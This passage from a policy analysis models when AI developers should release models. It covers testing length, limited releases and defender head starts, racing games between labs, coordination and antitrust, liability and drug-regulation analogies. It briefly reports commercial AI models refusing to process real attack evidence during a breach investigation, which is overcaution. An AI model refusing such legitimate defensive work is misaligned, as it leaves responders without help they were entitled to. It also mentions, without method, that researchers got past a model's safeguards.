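t* = 2 × ln(120/30) = 2.8 weeks

The table shows the result for other shares, which are all illustrative.

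| Share of normal profit earned | C per week | Best length of testing | Chance of finding the defect | Total cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | 1.75 weeks | 58% | $88 million |
| 20% | $40 million | 2.2 weeks | 67% | $88 million |
| 40% | $30 million | 2.8 weeks | 75% | $83 million |
| 60% | $20 million | 3.6 weeks | 83% | $72 million |

At 40%, the total cost of delay is almost the same as with no limited release. Each week of delay costs less, so the developer tests for longer and gains by catching more defects. Including $10 million in direct testing costs, the expected cost of the whole decision is $250 million if the developer releases the model to everyone at once, $208 million if it keeps the model back while testing, and $163 million if it sells to selected customers during the tests.

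These customers may also find problems that the developer's testers miss. If their reports raise the discovery rate, k, from 0.5 to 0.7, the best length falls to about 2.5 weeks and the chance of finding the defect rises to 82%. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar case to companies that buy AI. A pilot can teach them something useful for a later, larger purchase, and the faster they expect AI to improve, the more attractive a pilot can become compared with full deployment now.

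### Giving defenders a head start

A limited release can give a developer time for tests, and it can also let people who protect computer systems use the model to repair flaws before attackers have it. Landolt and colleagues model this as a game in which a developer chooses how long defenders have the new model to themselves. Defenders must find a flaw, write a repair, test it and distribute it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers have fewer steps to complete. The developer's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed amount for each week the public waits.

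When attackers and defenders get the same model at the same time, upgrading it from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview makes attacks about a quarter more frequent and hardly changes the defenders' welfare. Across the four model upgrades that Landolt and colleagues study, giving defenders early access is the best choice in 80% to 95% of random draws. The 95% figure is for the upgrade to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders first.

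For that model, the best head start is about 168 days if there are two flaws to repair at once and 84 days if there is one. Landolt and colleagues warn against reading either figure as a precise recommendation. A panel of five AI-simulated experts estimated the models' abilities by converting benchmark results into weekly chances of success. The random draws vary these estimates but keep the assumption that attackers stay a full generation behind until the public release.

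That assumption may already have failed. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues judge that the two models have similar strengths. A 168-day head start would have lasted longer than the advantage it was meant to protect. The limited release still had some value, since Fasano and colleagues report that the selected defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

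The best head start is also longer when delay costs less, as in the worked example. Landolt and colleagues set the weekly cost of delay at 5% of the weekly damage from one fully exposed flaw. For a developer that loses $50 million a week, this implies damage of $1 billion a week, and the developer would have to weigh all of that damage in its decision. If a limited release lowers the cost to $30 million a week, the implied damage is $600 million a week.

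### Whom restriction slows

Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) drops the assumption that attackers stay behind defenders. Well-equipped attackers may steal a model, copy its abilities or use a foreign one, while a small organisation that needs the model for defence may have no such alternative. Commey gives each group a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. In the paper's illustrative baseline, finding one takes sophisticated attackers 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years, so restricting the model gives attackers an advantage in access.

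After one year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the weights at the start would still help the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders at that point. These figures leave out casual attackers, who have little chance of finding a substitute and gain almost the full benefit of a public release, so they don't settle the matter in favour of publication. Even safeguards that experts can remove may deter casual attackers.

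Commey compares four policies by adding up benefits and harms over time, with a penalty for releases that can't be undone. The last column of the table shows how often each policy came out best when he varied 13 of the inputs.

| Policy | Net welfare at baseline | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% of cases |
| Selected defenders first, then published weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
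| Weights published at once, with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Weights published at once, with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages aren't probabilities, and they change with the ranges chosen for the inputs. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3% when Commey widened those ranges and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed them. The percentages also don't contradict the 80% to 95% from Landolt and colleagues, who compared a different set of policies and varied only the models' abilities. Both papers find early access useful when defenders can act on it before attackers catch up.

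Commey gives a formula for that chance. If defenders put protections in place at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that a typical defender finishes in time is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With his baseline rates of 2.5 a year for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, a 168-day head start succeeds 58% of the time, and an unlimited one only 72%. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast attackers (4), a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time. Speeding up repairs can therefore do more good than extending the head start.

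The Hugging Face break-in shows how restrictions can slow a defender. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack, commercial models refused to process the evidence because it contained real attack material. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. Commey cautions that this is one incident without a controlled comparison. The incident also doesn't show that every model should be downloadable, since a developer could instead approve emergency access for known responders.

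### How limited release can go wrong

A limited release can amount to a full release if the developer admits enough customers. Admitting more customers raises the developer's earnings and lowers its apparent cost of delay, but the calculation above leaves out any harm those customers cause. In the example, the expected loss from a full release is about $14 million a week. If a preview with 40% of the profit also carries 40% of this risk, the weekly cost of delay rises from $30 million to about $36 million, and the best length of testing falls from 2.8 weeks to 2.4. Limited release still does well in this case. It does much worse if a single customer can cause the whole loss, or if someone steals the model through a customer's account, because the tests may then finish too late to prevent the harm.

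Selected users may also miss problems that appear only at scale. Suppose a serious failure happens once in 100,000 conversations. A preview with 50,000 conversations has a 39% chance of producing it at least once, while a public release with 50 million would produce it about 500 times. Extending a preview won't reveal a problem if the selected users aren't the people it affects. A preview for security companies would reveal little about how a model might harm a distressed teenager, the kind of harm at issue in the states' lawsuits against OpenAI.

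A limited release lets the developer choose who gets access. Commey points out that this control protects the developer's subscription revenue, usage data and hold over customers, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Large companies are more likely to be chosen than the volunteers who maintain widely used software. In his baseline, the selected defenders have less than half the protective reach of an open release. He recommends tying defenders' head start to results such as tested repairs, protected systems and help for organisations that couldn't otherwise make the repairs. Without such conditions, outsiders can't tell it from early access for favoured customers.

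## Allowing for what rivals will do

In the worked example, a week's delay costs $50 million if the rival's launch date is fixed, but $2.6 million if the rival also launches a week later. Most of the $50 million therefore comes from launching later relative to the rival, rather than from the delay itself. To estimate which figure applies, a developer has to guess whether its rivals will delay too, while they make the same guess about the developer.

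### A two-week delay as a game

Suppose two firms have each finished a model, and each could spend two more weeks testing it. All the figures are illustrative:

- A firm that delays alone loses $100 million in profit, and its rival gains $60 million by winning some of its customers.
- If both firms delay, neither loses customers to the other. Each loses $20 million, because some customers spend less or buy from smaller companies.
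- A firm's own delay saves it $50 million in expected losses.

So when a firm delays alone, $20 million of its cost comes from releasing late and $80 million from releasing after its rival. The table shows each firm's gain or loss compared with both releasing immediately.

| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm delays | $30 million each | Firm −$50 million, rival $60 million |
| Firm releases | Firm $60 million, rival −$50 million | $0 each |

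If the rival delays, the firm makes $60 million by releasing and $30 million by delaying. If the rival releases, the firm makes nothing by releasing and loses $50 million by delaying. Releasing is better in both cases, so both firms release and make nothing, when each could have made $30 million if both had delayed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Under the rule for a single test, each firm would also release, since the delay costs $100 million and saves $50 million, but the rule doesn't show that both firms would be better off if they agreed to delay.

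The result depends on how much the testing saves. With the other figures unchanged, delaying is the better choice if testing saves more than $80 million when the rival also delays, or more than $100 million when the rival releases.

| Expected loss that testing prevents | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Less than $20 million | Both release, and an agreement to delay would help neither |
| $20 million to $80 million | Both release, though both would gain from delaying together |
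| $80 million to $100 million | Each delays if it expects the other to, and otherwise releases |
| More than $100 million | Both delay, whatever they expect |

Weaker competition would also change the outcome. If delaying alone cost less than $50 million and gave the rival less than $30 million, each firm would delay whatever the other did. An enforceable agreement to delay would also work if the penalty for releasing early were more than $30 million.

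Firms that face the same situation repeatedly may not need a penalty to keep an agreement. A firm that breaks the agreement gains an extra $30 million now but loses $30 million in every later round if its rival never cooperates again. If we ignore interest, the firm should keep the agreement as long as there is always at least an even chance of another round. This reasoning fails if the firms can't see what each other is doing, or if one of them believes the next release will decide the race.

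An accident at one firm might also hurt the other, for example by leading to stricter regulation. Suppose each firm's testing also saved its rival $20 million. Delaying together would then be worth $50 million to each firm, but both would still release, because each firm benefits from its rival's testing whether or not it tests its own model.

### Racing with and without information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. In it, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.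 When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. The cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

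s = μ/(e·n)

or full safety if this is more than 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A leader with a close rival therefore takes almost no precautions.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
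| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race generally becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities or when more teams compete. But if skill matters little and enmity is low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. And if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to beat a larger field.

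Armstrong and colleagues had no data, and they assumed a single race with one winner. AI developers release models every few months, and several earn money at the same time, so the percentages are little help in judging any real release.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), also a purely theoretical paper, finds a related problem with what warnings reveal to competitors. A laboratory can warn defenders about a dangerous ability only after finding evidence of it, so a competitor can take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead. If the competitive threat looks strong enough, the competitor sometimes speeds up its research. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this and withhold warnings more often. In some cases, paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to speed up a rival. Adding a confidential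 channel for warnings can reduce this effect.

### Other models of speed and safety

Other models divide the race into many small steps. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay a cost at each step, while unsafe ones move faster but may suffer a setback. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover an unsafe developer's conduct and refuse its product. Developers share the market in proportion to their speed, so one that moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival gets 60% of it instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of safety, this advantage disappears once the chance of discovery reaches one in six.

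Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race of this type on 338 people playing in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the predictions registered in advance, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

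In further analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, with odds about 80% higher in the fullest version of the analysis. Players who were behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The results suggest that seeing a rival cut corners can matter more than the size of the risk, though company boards may behave differently from people playing a short game.

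*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms that face a common risk of disaster. Racing can continue forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to slow down together. The model is similar to the two-week game, where both firms delay once testing saves them enough.

### A model of release timing

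*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint from March, comes closest to addressing when to release a finished model. In it, two firms each choose a release date. Each firm's model improves over time at a slowing rate and becomes less harmful as it improves. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market, and both firms value early profits more than late ones.

With Qi's illustrative inputs, including a 70% share for the first firm, competing firms release at time 0.38 (in arbitrary units). A firm with no rival would wait until 2.40, and the best time for society is 2.64. Competition accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64, and firms' disregard for harm to others accounts for the rest.

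However, Qi's formulas don't support the claim that both firms would release at 0.38. A firm that released alongside its rival at that time would earn 0.15, but it could earn 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. With these inputs, one firm should release early and the other should wait. This undermines the paper's prediction that rivals release at the same time. Qi supports that prediction with four major releases in November 2025, which could have come close together for many other reasons.

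Qi's conclusions about regulation depend on the assumption that a better model is a safer one, which is also doubtful. Extra development made GLM-5.3 better at exploiting security flaws, for example. In Qi's analysis, a minimum quality standard can produce the ideal release date. A compulsory waiting period can backfire if developers must stop improving a model when the wait begins, because they start the wait earlier to keep the same release date and release a worse model. The model improves if they can keep working on it during the wait.

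### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires for a type of danger if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

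The reasoning is that once attackers can use the rival's model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. In the two-week game, if the rival's release reduced what testing saves from $50 million to $10 million, a firm that delayed alone would lose $90 million instead of $50 million. This reasoning works for harm that attackers could do with either model, but not for harm that ChatGPT does to its own users, because a rival's release doesn't protect them.

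The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's should stop two firms from taking turns lowering their standards. But each firm judges for itself whose safeguards are stronger, and if both think the other's are weaker, both can lower their own. OpenAI plans to revise the framework and may remove the clause.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's commitment to pause development or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going, as Qi reports. Like OpenAI's clause, this is a claim about how little good a delay would do, and it leaves open the cost of delay. The claim is plausible for dangers that any leading developer could create, but less convincing for a defect in Anthropic's own model, which the company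 could use a delay to fix.

Anthropic's change is only one decision, so it is weak evidence for the model, though Qi calls it direct confirmation. Six months later, OpenAI did slow down alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI may have thought the danger was large enough to justify the loss, or it may have lost much less by pausing than it would have by releasing a model late.

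### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon more than 1,200. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it didn't ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explained the letter's main argument, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, like the two-week game.

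In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. The evaluators matter for any such agreement because rivals can see a late release much more easily than they can see slower research.

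*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation. One is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic would try a 14-day version on its own. Like a pause in internal use, the wait doesn't directly impose C on the company.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had already proposed a similar scheme, in which a failed test for dangerous abilities would trigger a pause among developers.

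### The antitrust obstacle

The firms in the game lose little by delaying together because their customers can't get a better model from either of them. That is also why an agreement to delay can break antitrust law, which protects customers from deals between competitors.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this amounts to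 an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

These are only allegations, but the risk of losing still affects the decision. If joint delay is worth $30 million to each firm, a 10% chance of paying $300 million cancels that benefit.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request, suspecting the companies of trying to protect themselves from competition. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many wanted official guidance. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.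 Another thought an ordinary standard-setting organisation might be enough.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can already do more together than the debate suggests. An agreement on which tests to run is probably easier to defend than one on when to release, because a firm that finishes the tests early can still release its model without waiting for the others.

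### The China objection

An agreement between American companies doesn't bind Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China won't (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in computing power.

The objection is more serious for longer delays. In the game, joint delay is worth $30 million to each firm, so a two-week agreement still pays unless an outside competitor takes more than that from each of them. Z.ai matched a leading American model in under five months, so the American lead was short, but much longer than two weeks. Amodei wants perhaps an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. Judging by GLM-5.3, American companies could not slow down that much on their own and stay ahead.

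Some researchers dispute that racing is in a country's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because racing raises the risk of disaster for the country that races and makes its opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and concludes that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments depend on how dangerous governments believe racing to be, and Bessent seems more worried about losing the race than about its dangers.

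### Critics who want a longer delay

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's proposals but estimates they would gain little time. In the forecasting model he uses, a 14-day wait after every new AI model delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these are midpoints of very wide ranges. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal.

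Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculates that even if disaster is six model generations away, delaying each generation by 14 days would gain only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. In the two-week game, that amounts to giving so much weight to the harm a delay might prevent that the rival's choice no longer matters.

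In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself. He argues that outside supervisors make a difference in banking because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

### Whether safety attracts customers and staff

Amodei's answer to the prisoner's dilemma is a "race to the top", in which a company gains by being safer and its rivals have to copy it. To see how this could work in the two-week game, suppose customers worth $R million switch from a firm that releases early to a rival that waits. A firm that delays alone then gets $(R − 50) million, and one that releases alone gets $(60 − R) million. If R is above 50, delaying is better whatever the rival does, so both firms delay and get $30 million each, although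 neither wins customers from the other.

That might not take many customers, since half a percent of the business was worth $52 million over two years in the earlier estimate. But customers would have to know which firm had tested its model for longer, and care enough to switch.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) argues that companies that build on a developer's model may pay the developer for extra safety training, because they bear the cost when the model behaves badly. The paper assumes that the developer itself faces no lawsuits or damage to its reputation, so customers can give it a reason to invest in safety even without those pressures. The result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how much real customers would pay.

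Amodei cites his own experience of how staff can influence rival companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but it has some independent support. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without its August pause. Anthropic faces pressure from staff too. One of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence.

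If a developer would lose researchers by releasing too early, it should count the cost of replacing them, and the research they would have done, as part of the expected loss that a delay prevents. It is less clear whether these benefits outweigh the losses from a delay. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for its mission, which suggests that gains in customers and recruits did not fully offset these losses, at least in the short run.

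## Counting harms and benefits that fall on others

A developer that measures its own gains and losses perfectly can still test a model for the wrong length of time, because a release also affects other people. The $5 billion loss in the worked example includes only what the developer pays. The social loss is the harm to everyone, including the developer. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. The developer's cost of delay also leaves out the harm to users, who go without a better model.

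### Two omissions with opposite effects

With the discovery rate k still at 0.5 and the chance of a defect p still at 5%, the best length of testing depends on the ratio of L − F, the saving from catching a defect, to C, the cost of each week of delay. As an illustration, suppose a missed defect would do another $45 billion of harm to outsiders and each week of delay would deprive users of $150 million of benefits. L − F then rises from $4.8 billion to $49.8 billion, and C from $50 million to $200 million.

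| What the calculation includes | L − F | C per week | Best length of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own gains and losses | $4.8 billion | $50 million | 1.75 weeks |
| Harm to outsiders as well | $49.8 billion | $50 million | 6.4 weeks |
| Harm to outsiders and lost user benefits | $49.8 billion | $200 million | 3.7 weeks |
| Lost user benefits but no harm to outsiders | $4.8 billion | $200 million | None |

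If the developer counts only its own gains and losses, it tests for about half as long as would be best for everyone. Its test is too short because including everyone multiplies L − F by 10.4 but C by only 4. If users lost more than about $470 million a week, C would grow by the larger factor, and the developer's 1.75-week test would be too long. At $600 million a week, the best length for everyone would be 1.3 weeks.

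Correcting only one of the omissions may not help. A developer that makes both stops testing after 1.75 weeks, which is $256 million worse on average than stopping after 3.7 weeks when the calculation includes everyone. If it counts harm to outsiders but still ignores its users' losses, it tests for 6.4 weeks, which is $254 million worse than 3.7. If it counts its users' losses but ignores harm to outsiders, it runs no test and gives up $1.36 billion of expected benefit.

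These sums count a dollar of harm to a bystander the same as a dollar of benefit to a user. Some people would reject that, because bystanders, unlike users, don't choose the product. Counting each dollar of harm to bystanders twice raises the best test length from 3.7 weeks to 4.9.

### What users lose by waiting

The $150 million is the hardest figure in the table to estimate. Users lose only what the new model is worth to them beyond its price and beyond the next best model they could use. Prices only hint at this amount. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus models, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). A customer who chose Fable for a task that needed a million output tokens on either model presumably expected at least $25 of extra value from it. That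 $25 goes to Anthropic and is already part of C. The customer's own benefit is whatever the improvement was worth above $25, which can't be determined from sales figures.

Part of C is a transfer to rivals, not a loss to society. In the two-week game between rivals, 60% of what a firm lost by delaying alone went to its rival. If the same share applies here, $30 million of the weekly $50 million is a transfer. Excluding it lowers the social cost of delay to $170 million a week and lengthens the best test to 4.0 weeks.

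The private and social costs of delay can move in opposite directions. An industry-wide delay can add almost no cost to the companies' accounts yet harm users more than any single company's delay would, because users can't switch to a rival's model.

### Why liability passes on only part of the harm

In principle, courts could correct the developer's account by making it pay for the harm it causes. Write H for the harm to outsiders, q for the chance that the victims sue and win, and W for the most the company is able to pay. Its expected payment is then

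q × min(H, W)

This equals H only if the victims always win and the company can always pay.

The difficulty of proving causation keeps q low. Victims generally have to show that the harm would not have happened without the model, and attackers rarely leave a record of using one that victims can see. Causation is even harder to prove when other models could have given the same help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same software flaws. If a criminal had exploited one of those flaws with Fable's help, Anthropic could have argued in court that weaker models could find it too.

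Some harms are too diffuse for anyone to sue over. Chakravorti keeps a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with the charity Oxfam from court cases, investigations and other records. One entry concerns a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm. If such a doctor missed a patient's cancer, the patient would struggle to trace the mistake to software. Chakravorti found no mention of this loss of skill in Anthropic's prospectus, and he wants the company to publish a separate statement of risks to the public.

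The limit W matters most for disasters. If Anthropic could pay only from its $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments, it could cover about 26% of the harm from a $500 billion disaster and under 3% from a $5 trillion one. Both disasters would cost the company the same amount, so it would have no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. Its shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares. Punitive damages, which make a company pay more than the harm in a particular case, can make up for the harm to victims who never sue, but they can't make a company pay more once it has run out of money.

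Insurance raises the amount available to victims, but only up to the policy limit, and insurers tend to exclude losses that they can't price. If the insurer charges less to a developer that tests more, the developer has a financial reason to test. If the premium doesn't depend on testing, insurance gives the developer less reason to test, because the insurer bears the loss.

Under full liability, a developer that ignored its users' losses would test for too long. In the example, it would test for 6.4 weeks instead of the ideal 3.7. It would choose 3.7 weeks if it had to pay for only 17% of the extra $45 billion. No court could find that percentage in practice, because it depends on how much users lose by waiting. But weak liability can partly offset a developer's neglect of its users, so stricter liability doesn't always improve the decision.

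### How drug regulators weigh the two mistakes

Drug regulators have faced this trade-off for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or isn't safe, or by keeping a good one from patients. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, calls these Type I and Type II errors, the statistical terms for false positives and false negatives. The first kind is much easier to see. Reporters can interview people harmed by a bad drug, but a patient who dies while the FDA is reviewing a good one may never have heard of the drug.

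A conventional clinical trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work through luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked whether that threshold suits every disease. They weighted each kind of error by its harm, using data on death and disability from disease in the United States, and looked for the threshold with the lowest expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no effective treatment, the best threshold was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was below 2.5%. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a version of the analysis in the *Journal of Econometrics*.

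A simplified calculation, separate from theirs, gives an idea of the values these thresholds imply. Suppose half of the drugs in final trials work, and a standard trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. Let A be the harm from approving a useless drug and B the harm from rejecting a working one. The trial measures a drug's effect in standard errors, with an average of 0 for a useless drug and δ = 3.24 for a working one. At the best cut-off, approving and rejecting the drug do equal expected harm, which gives

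z* = δ/2 + (1/δ)·ln(A/B)

If approving a useless drug is as bad as rejecting a working one, the best cut-off is 1.62 standard errors, and 5.3% of useless drugs pass. The usual 2.5% threshold is best if approving a useless drug is three times as bad as rejecting a working one. A threshold of 27.9% is best if rejecting the working drug is about 29 times as bad. A regulator that uses 2.5% for every disease therefore applies the same ratio whether or not patients have other treatments.

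A single testing period for all AI models would have the same fault. If a rival already sells a model nearly as good, users lose little by waiting. Suppose they lose $20 million a week instead of $150 million, and $30 million of the developer's lost profit goes to the rival. The best test then lasts 6.9 weeks. A model that gives users something they can't get elsewhere should reach them sooner, unless the same abilities also make it more dangerous, as they often will. For example, a model unusually good at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

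The comparison with medicine has limits. A patient who takes a new drug bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, so a dying patient may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy one wouldn't. But someone can use an AI model to attack other people, and the model's other users can't accept that risk on the victims' behalf. Drug trials also measure a drug's effect on patients directly, whereas a safety evaluation usually measures what a model can do, so the developer has to guess how people will use it.

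### What drug companies pay for speed

The United States also has a market that puts a price on regulatory delay. Since 2007, Congress has let the FDA give a priority review voucher to companies that develop treatments for certain neglected diseases. The holder can use the voucher to get a different drug reviewed about four months faster, or sell the voucher to another company. Later laws extended the scheme to treatments for rare childhood diseases and for some threats such as bioterrorism.

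Regeneron and Sanofi bought the first voucher ever sold, for $67.5 million in 2014. They used it for Praluent, a cholesterol drug, which the FDA approved about a month before Amgen's competing drug, Repatha. In 2015 AbbVie paid $350 million for another voucher. Spread over 17 weeks, these prices are about $4 million and $20 million a week. For several years after that, vouchers sold for around $100 million, or roughly $6 million a week.

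A company buys a voucher only if it expects to gain more than the price, so the price is a lower limit on what the buyer thinks four months are worth. The sale also suggests that speed was worth less for the seller's own drugs. Prices fall when more vouchers go on sale, even if no drug's cost of delay has changed. They are also a poor measure of the value to patients, since a drug that beats a near-identical rival to market can make its owner a lot of money without improving anyone's health.

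A company that buys a voucher gets faster review but still has to meet the same standard of evidence. But FDA staff who review one drug sooner may have to delay another, which would harm companies and patients who had no part in the sale. A similar market for places in a government AI-testing queue would reveal more about developers' cost of delay than outside estimates do. If the government used the proceeds to hire more evaluators, it could also shorten the queue for everyone.

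### The 30-day review in the June 2026 order

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

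An earlier version of the order had a 90-day review window. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the window to 30 days. If the review is on the critical path, the cut saves the developer in the worked example $429 million per release, but only about $22 million if its rivals wait just as long. The administration's concern makes most sense if foreign competitors would keep releasing models while American developers waited.

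The shorter window looks sensible in the worked example. With everyone's gains and losses counted, a 30-day test is only $18 million worse on average than a test of the best length, 3.7 weeks. A 90-day test would be about $85 million worse than releasing the model untested, because it finds hardly any more defects than the 30-day test and makes users wait two months longer. This assumes that government testers work as fast as the developer's own and at the same time. If they start only after the developer has finished, the total delay is longer and they have fewer defects left to find.

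The delay to the public may also exceed 30 days. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the window ends before trusted partners get the model, and the public usually waits longer. Outsiders can't check how the government handles this second delay. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised its detailed framework in August but had not published it by September.

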